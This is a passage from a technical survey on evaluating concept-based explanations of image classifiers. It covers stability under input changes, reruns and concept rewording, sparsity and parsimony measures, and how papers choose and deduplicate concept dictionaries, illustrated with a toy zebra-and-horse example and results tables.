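| ImageNet | 67.0% | 99.94% | 76.0% |
| COCOLogic | 75.4% | 97.9% | 65.8% |

The verifier beats the ordinary network on two of the three datasets, but its concepts come from CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of captioned images, which may account for much of the advantage. High soundness is easy to achieve on its own, since a classifier that always abstained would score 100%. An earlier version of the game that selected pixels instead of concepts had a soundness of 99.7% on ImageNet but a completeness of only 35%.

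Turan and colleagues state that their definition gives no causal guarantee. Arthur is also non-linear, so the reader learns which concepts Arthur received, up to 32 on photographs, but not how it combined them. If a misleading concept goes with a class throughout the training data, Morgana has no counterexample to exploit. Turan and colleagues tested this on rendered scenes in which irrelevant attributes, such as the colour grey, went with particular classes in the training data but not in the test data. With three classes and no training images that broke the pattern, Arthur lost 5.2 percentage points between validation and test, and an ordinary non-linear bottleneck lost 3.7. With 105 pattern-breaking images added, Arthur lost 2.3 points and the ordinary bottleneck lost 4.3.

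## Stability: under changes to the image, the training run and the concept set

An explanation of a prediction can be correct and still be hard to rely on, because a second attempt to explain it may give a different answer. Papers that measure "stability" use different definitions of a second attempt.

| Kind of stability | What changes | What one compares |
|---|---|---|
| Input stability | the image, slightly | the explanations of the two images |
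| Rerun stability | the random seed, or the data from which the method learns its concepts | the two dictionaries |
| Stability under a changed concept set | the wording or choice of concepts | the concept values before and after |

Stability can mean different things even within one paper. In *GLANCE*, Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022) explain a classifier by training an image generator to imitate it. They call an explanation stable if it changes little when they add noise to the image. They also map how the features influence one another, and call that map stable if it comes out the same on different subsets of the data.

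### A slightly altered image

PACE's score is the change in the concept activations divided by their original size. Suppose a slight blur moves the zebra picture's embedding from (0.8, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.5, 0.1). The difference has length 0.224 and the original has length 0.9, so the score is 0.248.

Kori and colleagues make several noisy copies of an image, explain each one, and use the negative of the explanations' average variance as the score, so higher is better. For the zebra picture and its blurred copy, the variances of the three activations are 0.01, 0.0025 and 0, which gives a score of −0.0042. This score depends on the units, so multiplying every activation by ten would make the variance a hundred times larger, while PACE's ratio would stay at 0.248. Kori and colleagues report −0.02 for GLANCE and −2.53 for Grad-CAM, a heatmap method. Part of that gap may be a difference in units,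 unless the two sets of scores were on the same scale.

For self-explaining networks, whose concept weights vary with the input, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a ratio:

L(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

Here h(x) is the list of concept values and θ(x) is the list of weights, so a low ratio means that the weights change little compared with the concept values. The toy classifier's weights never change, so its ratio for the pair of pictures is 0, the best possible score. PACE's formula gives 0.248 for the same pair. If the zebra weight for stripes had dropped from 4 to 3 on the blurred copy, the ratio would have been 1/0.224, or about 4.5.

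The ratio also measures the worst case, whereas the other two scores average over the alterations the researcher tried. That makes it a stricter test, but only if the search for the worst case is thorough. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could use gradients to find the worst neighbour of an image for their own self-explaining network. For the post-hoc methods they had to search by trial and error, with at most 40 evaluations for LIME and 200 for the others. A short search tends to miss the worst case, so the post-hoc methods, which all scored as less stable than the self-explaining network, were probably even less stable than they appeared.

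In their most telling example, adding a little noise to a handwritten digit changed the classifier's predicted probability by no more than 0.0001, yet the post-hoc explanations changed considerably. The steady prediction matters because an explanation should change when the classifier's own calculation does. The calculation does change in the zebra example, where the logits go from 3.7 and 1.3 to 3.0 and 1.6, and the probability of zebra falls from 92% to 80%. An explainer that returned (0.8, 0.4, 0.1) for both pictures would be perfectly stable but wrong about the second. A stability score is therefore much easier to interpret if the paper also reports how far the predictions moved.

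### Rewording the concepts

When a language model supplies the concepts for a concept bottleneck model, the explanation may also depend on the wording of those concepts. In a label-free bottleneck, GPT-3 lists concepts for the classes, CLIP scores how well each concept fits each training image, and the bottleneck learns to reproduce those scores. The explanation of the zebra picture should stay the same if GPT-3 writes "bands" instead of "stripes".

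In *Faithful Vision-Language Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lai, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this by having GPT-3 replace 5% or 10% of the words in the list with synonyms. They also added slight noise to CLIP's text embeddings and to the images. Their measure of change has the same form as PACE's, and they applied it to the class outputs as well as the concept values.

They then trained an adjusted model, the Faithful Vision-Language Concept model, to meet four conditions. Its highest-ranked concepts should overlap with those of the original bottleneck and keep their places when the concept values are disturbed slightly. Its predictions should be close to the original's and withstand a slight disturbance. The overlap conditions are looser than PACE's ratio. For example, the top two concepts for both the zebra picture and its blurred copy are stripes and mane, so the overlap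 is complete even though the relative change is 0.248.

The table shows the relative change after GPT-3 replaced 10% of the words.

| Dataset | Concept values, original | Concept values, adjusted | Outputs, original | Outputs, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.199 | 0.001 | 0.084 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.194 | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.005 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.232 | 0.012 | 0.341 | 0.002 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.226 | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.001 |

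Lai and colleagues report an average reduction of 90% across all the disturbances they tried, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the bird images, both models were right about 74% of the time after the rewording, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary network.

The adjusted model had an advantage, since its training included a search for damaging disturbances of the concept values and the original's did not. The test is also fairly mild, because swapping in synonyms keeps the list in the same order, so one can compare each concept with its replacement. If GPT-3 wrote a new list from scratch, the concepts might not pair up this way, and Lai and colleagues' definition covers only one list at a time.

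Image noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 changed the original model's concept values by 17% on the bird dataset, more than replacing 5% of the words did (13%). This is puzzling, because a trained network should barely react to noise that small. If Lai and colleagues retrained the concept layer for each test, some of the change may have come from the retraining, and the score would partly measure stability across training runs.

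Lai and colleagues use "faithful" to mean stable and close to the original bottleneck. None of the four conditions requires the value for "stripes" to depend on stripes, so a leaky model could meet them all.

### Matching the dictionaries of two runs

To compare two runs of a method that finds its own concepts, one first has to decide which concept in the second run corresponds to which in the first. The usual score tries to be as generous as possible:

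stability(D, D′) = max over pairings of (1/K) Σₖ cos(dₖ, d′ₖ)

where d′ₖ is the direction in the second dictionary that the pairing assigns to dₖ. The cosine is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. With thousands of concepts nobody can try every pairing, but a standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best one.

In the toy case, suppose the first run finds stripes (1, 0, 0), mane (0, 1, 0) and grass (0, 0, 1). The second run finds stripes and grass again, but its third direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0), a mixture of stripes and mane. The best pairing matches stripes with stripes, grass with grass, and mane with the mixture, at cosines of 1, 1 and 0.6, which gives a score of 0.87. The mixture is closer to stripes, with a cosine of 0.8, but stripes is already matched. Without the one-to-one rule, the second run's stripes and mixture could both be matched to the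 first run's stripes, and the score would rise to 0.93 even though the second run has no separate direction for mane.

A score like this needs a baseline, because even unrelated dictionaries show some similarity by chance when their directions are paired as well as possible. *PhysSAE* (2026), a paper on networks that solve physics equations, therefore also reports the score for two random dictionaries of the same size. For 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, a rough calculation gives a baseline of about 0.1.

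A method can have high rerun stability and low input stability, or the reverse. If k-means always finds the same centres, at (1.6, 0, 0) for stripes and (0, 1.6, 0) for mane, its rerun stability is perfect. But it would assign a patch at (0.81, 0.79, 0) to stripes and a nearly identical patch at (0.79, 0.81, 0) to mane. PACE's formula gives a relative change of 1.41 for that pair, the largest possible for an explanation with a single active concept. The cap on active concepts in an SAE can cause similar jumps. Conversely, an SAE may explain a picture and its blurred copy almost identically with one dictionary, then learn a very different dictionary from the next seed. Input stability doesn't measure this difference because it compares explanations from the same run.

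### Building concept directions out of data

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues measured how much SAEs change between runs. They trained a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest activations for each patch, four times on embeddings from the vision model DINOv2, changing only the random seed. The similarity between the learned dictionaries was only about 0.5. For example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had a cosine similarity of just 0.58 with its closest match in another. Changing 5% or 10% of the data had a similar effect.

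Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that half the concepts survive a rerun and the other half are new. The average cosine similarity of 0.5 doesn't establish this on its own, because it would be the same if every concept had rotated by 60 degrees.

They think the problem is that an ordinary SAE can put its directions anywhere, including where the network never produces an embedding. An archetypal SAE has to build each direction out of real embeddings:

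dₖ = Σᵢ wₖᵢ cᵢ, with every wₖᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wₖᵢ = 1

The cᵢ are embeddings from the data, and this kind of weighted average is called a convex combination. For example, an even mixture of the toy flank patch (1.6, 0, 0) and mane patch (0, 1.6, 0) is (0.8, 0.8, 0). Like NMF, convex combinations rule out "stripes minus mane" because the weights can't be negative.

DINOv2 produces more than 250 million patch embeddings for ImageNet, far too many to give each one a weight in every concept. Fel and colleagues therefore ran k-means first and used its 32,000 cluster centres as the cᵢ. Averaging patches into centres loses the most extreme embeddings, which the SAE needs for accurate reconstruction. A relaxed version compensates by adding a small, bounded correction to each direction.

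The table gives results for 2,000 concepts on DINOv2. R² is the share of the variation in the embeddings that the method reproduces. Coherence normally means the highest cosine between any two directions in the same dictionary. Stable rank is a rough count of how many independent directions the dictionary uses.

| Method | Rerun stability | R² | Coherence | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% | 0.728 | 141.6 |
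| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9% | 0.560 | 128.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% | 0.999 | 5.4 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% | 0.999 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% | 0.973 | 5.9 |

The relaxed version is as stable as the NMF methods, and its R² is only 0.2 percentage points lower than the TopK SAE's.

However, all three stable methods have a very low stable rank and a coherence close to 1, so at least some of their directions are near-duplicates. Fel and colleagues regard the low rank as a sign of useful structure, but it also makes dictionaries easier to match, because a direction that resembles many others has many acceptable matches. The fair baseline would be two random dictionaries that obey the same constraint, and could score well above 0.1.

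The starting point also affects stability. In the published pseudocode, each concept starts at the cluster centre with the same index. If the four runs shared one set of centres, they all started from the same dictionary, while the ordinary SAEs presumably started from different random ones. Repeating the experiment with a fresh k-means run for each seed would show how much of the 0.927 comes from the constraint.

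### Common concepts and rare ones

The concepts with the highest average activation can be stable across training runs even when the dictionary as a whole is not. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained five SAEs with different seeds on SigLIP2, a model that embeds images and captions in the same space. Each SAE had 4,096 concepts, and the average match score between dictionaries was 0.16. When only the 512 concepts with the highest average activation in each run were compared, the score was 0.92.

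Both figures can be right because the first counts every concept equally. The top 512 are an eighth of the dictionary, so they contribute 0.92/8, or 0.115, to the overall average. The other 3,584 then need to average only about 0.05 to bring the total to 0.16. That is lower than expected even for random directions of length 1, possibly because Papadimitriou and colleagues allow directions shorter than 1, which lower the score.

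The top 512 concepts account for about 99% of all activation. They include concepts such as "red" and "two women", which help to reconstruct many embeddings, so they appear in every run. Rare concepts such as "yaks" do little to reduce the total error, and whether they appear in a given run depends largely on chance. Papadimitriou and colleagues also changed the training data from five images per caption to five captions per image. The most active concepts stayed much the same, although the evidence for this is a set of maps of the concept space rather than a matching score.

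They conclude that SAEs are reliable if one concentrates on the heavily used concepts. That works for describing the embedding space as a whole, but less well for explaining a classifier. A concept that is rare across the dataset can decide a particular prediction, so an explanation of why the network predicted "yak" should include the yak concept even if it is rarely active. High activation doesn't imply importance either. Grass could be the most active concept in the toy dataset and still have no effect on the choice between zebra and horse. Weighting the matching score by each concept's effect on a class's logit would make more sense for explaining that class.

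### Solving for the activations

Two training runs can learn the same dictionary and still explain an image differently. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the embeddings equally well but activate different concepts. For example, suppose a dictionary contains stripes (1, 0, 0), mane (0, 1, 0) and "striped mane" (0.71, 0.71, 0). The embedding (0.5, 0.5, 0) is then half a unit each of stripes and mane, or 0.71 units of striped mane. If the cap allows two active concepts, both answers are permitted and have the same reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues therefore want the activations to match between runs, as well as the directions. Their own SAE discourages combinations of concepts that can replace each other in this way.

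ConSDL, the method that Choi, Lim and colleagues present in *Beyond SAEs* (October 2026), starts from the activations. An ordinary SAE computes these with a single linear layer, which is fast but often inaccurate when directions overlap. If the dictionary contains stripes (1, 0, 0) and the mixture (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the embedding is exactly the mixture, an encoder that only measures how far the embedding extends along each direction gives 0.8 for stripes and 1 for the mixture, when the correct activations are 0 and 1. Choi and colleagues suspected that training on such errors leads different runs to different dictionaries.

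ConSDL repeats these steps for each batch of embeddings:

1. For each embedding x, find the non-negative activations a that minimise ½‖x − Da‖² + λ Σₖ aₖ. The second term favours solutions with few active concepts. The search takes 30 iterations.
2. Keep the chosen concepts but recompute their activations without the second term, which makes them too small. With λ = 0.1, an embedding of 0.8 units of pure stripes would first get an activation of 0.7, and this step restores the 0.8.
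3. Update the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error, with a penalty for concepts that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six kinds of SAE on two vision models and two language models, using three dictionary sizes, three levels of sparsity and three seeds. Across all these settings, ConSDL averaged 0.84 for dictionary consistency (the matching score above) and 0.78 for activation consistency (the correlation between the activations of matched concepts). These scores are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average for the six SAEs, and 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best SAE on each measure.

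The gain in activations is the more impressive one, as the results for the largest dictionaries on the vision model CLIP show:

| Method | Dictionary consistency | Activation consistency |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.558 | 0.499 |
| MP-SAE, which picks concepts one at a time | 0.694 | 0.276 |
| iSAE, from Nelson and colleagues | 0.683 | 0.588 |
| ConSDL | 0.780 | 0.744 |

MP-SAE finds fairly similar directions in each run but uses them very differently, so its two runs would often give different explanations of the same picture. Choi and colleagues left the archetypal SAE out of the comparison because they could not get sufficiently stable results from it in their settings. Its 0.927 therefore still lacks independent support.

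Their experiments also show that duplicates inflate the matching score. Removing the penalty in the third step raised ConSDL's dictionary consistency on CLIP from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of its 12,288 concepts were then duplicates, compared with one when the penalty was applied. The version with duplicates would rank higher on rerun stability alone, which is another reason to recalculate the archetypal SAE's score after removing near-duplicates.

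On CLIP with the largest dictionary, ConSDL took about 23 times as long as a TopK SAE to compute the activations for a patch, and about ten times as long to train. Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL only on small models, the largest with about 160 million parameters.

### From repeatable to true

Choi and colleagues offer some evidence that consistency indicates accuracy as well as repeatability. They made artificial embeddings from known dictionaries, in 16 settings that varied the number of concepts and how unevenly the concepts occurred. Across methods and settings, dictionary consistency correlated with recovery of the true dictionary (r = 0.90), and activation consistency correlated with recovery of the true activations (r = 0.99).

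Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because two runs that both recover the true dictionary must agree with each other. The rest is informative because it shows that the methods seldom repeated a wrong answer across runs, but this depends on which methods were compared. A program that ignored the embeddings and always printed the same 3,072 random directions would have a consistency of 1 and a recovery score close to chance, and including a few such programs would ruin the correlation. Choi and colleagues accept that consistency doesn't establish recovery by itself, and Nelson and colleagues treat consistency as a prerequisite for finding the true concepts.

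Dictionaries that learn very little can also score fairly well on tests other than stability. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE keeps its random starting values. On a test of how well five concepts can identify a property of the input, these versions scored only 3–8% below the fully trained ones. A dictionary frozen at the same random values in every run would be perfectly stable across reruns and still get a decent score on that test.

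The same doubt applies, in a weaker form, to any strong constraint. A tighter constraint leaves fewer dictionaries for a method to return, so agreement between two runs means less. An archetypal SAE is less open to this doubt than the random program because its constraint comes from the network's own embeddings, but those embeddings also depend on the pictures. If every zebra patch in the data contained some savanna, every mixture of zebra patches would too, and each rerun would make the same mistake of including savanna in the zebra concept.

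Low rerun stability doesn't prove that an explanation is false. In the toy classifier, we can replace the stripes and mane directions with (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). The new dictionary's match score with the old one is only 0.80, but it gives the same zebra logit of 3.7 if the new directions have importances of about 3.5 and 2.1 and grass is unchanged. Both explanations reproduce the classifier's calculation, and a reader who saw only one would wrongly think it was the only way to divide up the decision.

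Reruns can't show whether a repeatable dictionary is also correct. Fel and colleagues tested correctness in two other ways. In the first, they made collages of four objects each and checked whether, for each object, a single concept indicated its presence. The relaxed archetypal SAE was right 94–96% of the time, depending on the vision model, and the TopK SAE 81–83%. The TopK figure is less good than it sounds, because the collages drew on between 9 and 20 kinds of object, so always answering "absent" would be right 56–80% of the time.

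The second test bears more directly on what a classifier uses. For each class, Fel and colleagues found the concept direction closest to the head's weight vector. With 32,000 concepts, the average cosine on a ResNet-50 was 0.62 for the loosest archetypal version and 0.31 for the TopK SAE. On ConvNeXt, it was 0.56 against 0.17. With only 512 concepts, however, the same archetypal version did worse than the TopK SAE on ConvNeXt, at 0.12 against 0.17. These results are better evidence for archetypal SAEs than the stability score is, at least for large dictionaries. But a correct dictionary needn't score 1. If a class depended equally on nine perpendicular concepts, each would have a cosine of only a third with the class's weight vector. Kumar and Ahuja's copy of the head, which has one concept per class, would score 1 despite being uninformative.

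## Sparsity and parsimony: few concepts per image and few concepts in all

An explanation is sparse if it uses few concepts for one image, and parsimonious if the whole dictionary is small. On ConvNeXt, the archetypal SAE matched the head's weight vectors much better with 32,000 concepts than with 512. Nobody could read through 32,000 concepts, but readers may not have to, because an SAE usually describes a patch with a few dozen at most.

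Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two examples. In the first, a dictionary of four concepts describes three images, with activations of (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The fourth concept's centre is the average of the other three, and no image uses it. The explanations are sparse, but the dictionary is not parsimonious because the fourth concept is redundant. The second example has three concepts, with activations of (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). No concept is redundant, so Wang and colleagues call this dictionary parsimonious, but the explanations are not sparse because every image uses two concepts.

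PACE measures sparsity by the share of activations near zero, which is 0.75 for each of the three images in the first example. Deleting the useless fourth concept would improve the dictionary and leave each image with the same single concept, but it would lower the sparsity score to 0.67. PACE measures parsimony by K, the number of concepts in the dictionary, which doesn't show that one of the four is redundant.

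### Measuring sparsity in one image

The same problem affects the zebra picture. Its activations of (0.8, 0.4, 0.1) become (0.615, 0.308, 0.077) when rescaled to sum to 1. All three exceed PACE's threshold of 0.1/3, so sparsity is 0. Suppose the dictionary also had seven concepts that never fire, such as "propeller" and "teapot". Seven of the ten activations would then be near zero, so sparsity would be 0.7, although the reader would still see the same three concepts of stripes, mane and grass.

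Work on SAEs usually reports the number of active concepts, which is 3 in both cases. Hurley and Rickard (2008) compare fifteen measures used in signal processing in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*. They object that a count treats a tiny value the same as a large one, so a little noise can make the count useless. Counting only the values above a threshold helps, but the result then depends on the threshold. The objection matters less for an SAE that sets all but its k largest activations to exactly zero, but the designer of such an SAE chooses the count in advance, so it isn't a finding about the network.

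Hurley and Rickard prefer the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth. For n values sorted from smallest to largest, it is

G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σᵢ xᵢ)

It is 0 when all the values are equal and (n − 1)/n when one value is positive and the rest are zero. For the zebra picture it is (−2 × 0.077 + 0 × 0.308 + 2 × 0.615)/3 = 0.36. Adding the seven unused concepts raises it to 0.81.

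Hurley and Rickard consider this increase desirable. They set six criteria for a measure of sparsity, and of the fifteen measures they compare, only the Gini index meets them all. One criterion, "Babies", requires sparsity to rise when people with no wealth join the population. Another, "Cloning", requires it to stay the same when an identical second population joins the first. These criteria are reasonable for comparing signals of different lengths, but they suit concept explanations less well, because an unused concept doesn't shorten the explanation and a duplicate of every concept doubles its length.

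*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) avoids both problems by scaling the activations so that their squares add up to 1, then adding up the scaled activations. The result lies between 1 and √K, and m equally active concepts give √m. The zebra picture scores 1.44, about the same as two equally active concepts.

| Measure | Stripes, mane and grass | With seven unused concepts | With every concept duplicated |
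|---|---|---|---|
| Share near zero (higher is sparser) | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Gini index (higher is sparser) | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Number of active concepts (lower is sparser) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Sum at unit length (lower is sparser) | 1.44 | 1.44 | 2.04 |

The first two measures give better scores to less parsimonious dictionaries, which is a problem for anyone who wants both sparsity and parsimony. They have some merit, since using 10 concepts out of 1,000 is more selective than using 10 out of 20. But the last two are better for measuring how long an explanation is.

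A combined score can have the same problem. Panousis and Marcos define Clarity as the harmonic mean of accuracy, precision (the share of concepts marked active that are really present) and the share of concepts that are inactive. Suppose a bottleneck correctly marks stripes, mane and grass as present and predicts "zebra". If those are its only concepts, Clarity is 0 because none is inactive. Adding seven more concepts, all correctly marked absent, would raise it to 0.875. Such extreme cases are unlikely with hundreds of concepts, but the size of the dictionary still affects the score.

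Bhusal and colleagues applied the Gini index to the importances of a class's concepts, not to the activations in one image. The index rose as they increased K from 5 to 50, and they took this to mean that the concepts were becoming more selective. Some of the rise, however, comes from the increase in K itself. If two concepts always shared all the importance equally, the index would still go from 0.6 at K = 5 to 0.96 at K = 50.

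Comparisons at the same K are sounder. On ImageNet with 25 concepts per class, the ResNet-34 scores were 0.537 for ICE, 0.835 for CRAFT and 0.895 for FACE. An index of G is equivalent to K(1 − G) concepts sharing the importance equally, or about 12 concepts for ICE, 4 for CRAFT and 3 for FACE. On COCO, FACE scored 0.947. With 25 concepts, that score requires the top concept to hold at least 84% of the importance on average. Such a short explanation is easy to read, but the top concept may be nearly the same as the class itself.

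### Active concepts that make no difference

A concept's effect on a prediction depends on both its activation and its importance, so either one alone can be misleading. For the zebra picture, the zebra logit is 2.4 higher than the horse logit. Stripes contribute +3.2 to this gap, mane −0.8 and grass 0, so three concepts are active but only two affect the choice between zebra and horse.

A concept can also affect the prediction by being absent. Many bottleneck models standardise each concept's value before the last layer, so that its average over the training images is zero. A horse with no stripes then has a negative value for stripes, which lowers the zebra logit. The explanation should include the absence of stripes, but a count of active concepts would leave it out.

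Some recent work on bottlenecks therefore counts contributions. The number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a class. In the toy classifier, zebra has three and horse has two, so NEC is 2.5. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, extend NEC to the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which measures sparsity for individual decisions. They compare bottlenecks only at equal sparsity, because a model that sums many tiny contributions can gain accuracy through leakage.

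*Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such models. For one bird photograph, the five largest contributions in the LaBo bottleneck added up to about 0.05 and all the others to 4.12, so a top-five list would explain almost nothing about that prediction. In another bottleneck, DN-CBM, the top two concepts were "landing" and "Worcestershire", at 0.52 and 0.17, and the concepts outside the top five added 1.48. Zhao and colleagues' own model, PS-CBM, used only four concepts, led by dark webbed feet and dark brown plumage, and the remainder was zero. Zhao and colleagues chose these examples themselves.

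The number of concepts can also vary with the difficulty of the image. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, put the concepts in a fixed order and train the bottleneck to predict from only the first l of them, with l chosen at random at each training step. To classify an image, the model adds concepts in that order until its confidence passes a threshold. Suppose the toy classifier did this with stripes first, mane second and a threshold of 90%. The zebra picture would need only stripes, which give a 96% probability of zebra. A horse at (0, 1.2, 0.3) would be at 50% after stripes and reach 92% with the mane.

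The full toy classifier gives the zebra only 92%, because the mane counts slightly against it. Stopping early leaves out the mane, so the confidence is higher. The explanation is still correct about the shortened calculation, which never used the mane.

### How papers choose K

Dictionary sizes differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and they don't all count the same thing.

| Method | K | What the dictionary covers |
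|---|---|---|
| ICE | 10 | one class |
| ACE, CRAFT and FACE | 25 | one class |
| PACE | 100 | the whole dataset |
| PS-CBM | 545 on average | the whole dataset |
| FaCT | 8,192 or 16,384 | the whole dataset |
| Archetypal SAE | up to 32,000 | the whole dataset |

At 25 concepts per class, the 1,000 ImageNet classes would need 25,000 concepts, more than FaCT uses. Someone who wants to understand one class may not care, but someone auditing the whole classifier would have to go through all 25,000. The difference also affects PACE's comparison with CRAFT, which lists 100 concepts for each method. If CRAFT learned 100 for every class, as its near-zero faithfulness suggests, it had 20,000 for the 200 bird species.

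Papers also choose K for different reasons. Bhusal and colleagues kept CRAFT's value of 25 after finding that faithfulness levelled off around there. De Santis and colleagues start with an SAE, ask a language model to name each concept, and then have it label up to 1,000 images per concept. To keep the labelling manageable, they limit the dictionary to four times the length of the embedding, although SAEs for language models have used up to 256 times. For an embedding of 768 numbers, these ratios give 3,072 and 196,608 concepts.

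AnyBottle lets the task set the number. Stammer and colleagues train an ordinary classifier, the teacher, on the embeddings and then build a bottleneck that imitates it, one concept at a time. Each round has four steps:

1. Find the images on which the bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's.
2. In those images, find the patches that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck, and list the SAE concepts active there.
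3. Add the listed concept that best accounts for the remaining difference in outputs across the dataset.
4. Retrain the bottleneck.

The process stops when the bottleneck is nearly as accurate as the teacher, when new concepts no longer help, or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds. Stammer and colleagues report accuracy close to or above the teacher's on six image and two text datasets, with about a tenth as many concepts as other bottlenecks that need no labelled concepts. They argue that a person can check a few dozen concept names but not thousands. This is probably the best practical reason for parsimony, because even a very sparse explanation is of little use if nobody has checked what its concepts mean.

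Zhao and colleagues propose a score that weighs accuracy against K:

CEA = accuracy / (logₖ m)^β

m is the number of concepts, k is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts needed to tell the classes apart, and β sets the penalty for extra concepts. Telling 200 bird species apart takes at least eight yes-or-no answers, so k = 8. With β = 0.25, the value used in the experiments, an accuracy of 70% gives a CEA of 0.57 with 100 concepts and 0.49 with 8,192. The table shows averages over eleven datasets for six of the nine bottlenecks compared.

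| Model | Concepts | Accuracy | CEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Res-CBM | 291 | 71.8% | 56.7% |
| PS-CBM | 545 | 78.3% | 59.0% |
| VLG-CBM | 732 | 75.2% | 57.0% |
| DCBM | 2,048 | 70.9% | 49.5% |
| LaBo | 7,900 | 72.8% | 51.6% |
| DN-CBM | 8,192 | 77.3% | 53.4% |

Using more concepts did not reliably improve accuracy. An ordinary linear classifier on the same embeddings averaged 76.3%, so PS-CBM lost no accuracy by using 545 concepts. However, the ranking depends on β. DN-CBM would rank second with no penalty, but with β = 0.25 it falls behind Res-CBM, which is 5.5 points less accurate.

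A perfect CEA is also not a good goal, because eight concepts that encoded each bird's species number in binary would achieve it without explaining anything. The formula fails for two classes, as in the zebra-and-horse example, because k is then 1 and a logarithm to base 1 is undefined.

### Redundant concepts

K is the total number of concepts, including repeats. Bottlenecks that generate a separate list for each class tend to repeat concepts. In Zhao and colleagues' illustration, "a tail" is listed separately for aeroplanes, birds and horses. Sharing one list among all the classes removes the repeats, but then a concept such as "hooves" can affect the score for "aeroplane".

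PS-CBM shares each concept only among the classes it fits. It uses CLIP to score every concept on every training image and merges two concepts if their lists of scores have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9996. The merged concept belongs to every class that had either one. The threshold is less strict than it looks. CLIP probably gives most pairs of images and phrases fairly similar positive scores, so even unrelated concepts have lists that point in almost the same direction. Each class can also keep a few concepts of its own. Allowing one such concept per class raised accuracy sharply, and allowing more than two added little.

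De Santis and colleagues merge concepts by name instead, using a language model's embeddings of the names and a threshold of 0.98. They also discard SAE concepts that almost never fire, provided this barely affects the classifier's predictions.

These tests can give different results. If savanna appeared in every zebra picture and no others, "savanna" and "stripes" could have nearly identical scores and PS-CBM might merge them, but comparing their names would keep them separate. Neither test is sure to detect the redundant concept in Wang and colleagues' first example. Its centre is the average of three others. If those are perpendicular and equally long, its cosine similarity with each is only 0.58, so a test that compares concepts in pairs would keep it. Removing concepts that never fire would eliminate it, but only because no image in the example uses it.

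*Less is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that a short list of concepts needs variety. It starts from Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which draws a separate heatmap for each neuron, or about 8,000 per image for a ResNet-34. The paper's method, DCNE, takes the 300 most relevant heatmaps and uses NMF to condense them to ten, which should be "few, diverse, and human-interpretable".

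To test it, they annotated 300 photographs, outlining the features that a bird guide uses to tell five species apart, such as a yellow belly or white wing stripes. They then measured how well the best-matching heatmap overlapped each feature. The 300 CRP heatmaps did best on average and DCNE's ten came second. The ten most relevant CRP heatmaps did much worse for every species and feature, because they tended to highlight the same part of the bird. Ranking concepts by importance and keeping the top ten can fill most of the list with near-duplicates.

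The study does not score diversity separately. The heatmaps' overlap with a bird guide shows whether they match what experts look for, which may not be what the network uses. For most species this overlap kept improving up to about 25 heatmaps, but Kondapaneni and colleagues chose ten, partly to help readers by staying near the limit of about seven items that the psychologist George Miller proposed in 1956.

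### The case for a long list

A short list of concepts may be unable to describe the network accurately, although everything so far assumes that it can. De Santis and colleagues cite the superposition hypothesis, which says that networks learn more features than they have neurons. This is possible if the features seldom occur together, because their directions can then overlap without much confusion.

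A less parsimonious dictionary, meaning one with more concepts, can give a sparser and more accurate explanation. Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates but the network uses them for three features: stripes at (1, 0), mane at (0, 1) and spots at (0.71, 0.71). A leopard with one unit of spots has the embedding (0.71, 0.71). A dictionary containing only stripes and mane reconstructs this embedding perfectly, but it explains the leopard as 0.71 units of stripes and 0.71 of mane, neither of which is in the picture. A dictionary containing all three features explains the leopard correctly with one active concept, spots.

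This is the main argument for dictionaries with thousands of concepts, and it is a good argument against fixing K at 100. But it doesn't justify every large dictionary, because some of the extra concepts in an SAE never fire, some are duplicates, and some are narrow pieces of a broader concept.

Similarly, if a prediction depends on hundreds of small contributions, as LaBo's did, a list of five is misleading however easy it is to read. The designer of a bottleneck can train a model that uses fewer concepts, but someone explaining a finished classifier can't, so the length of the explanation should depend on what the classifier does. One compromise is to show the largest contributions and then a total for everything else, as Zhao and colleagues do in their examples. The reader can then see how much of the prediction the short list accounts for.

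### Which concepts end up on the list

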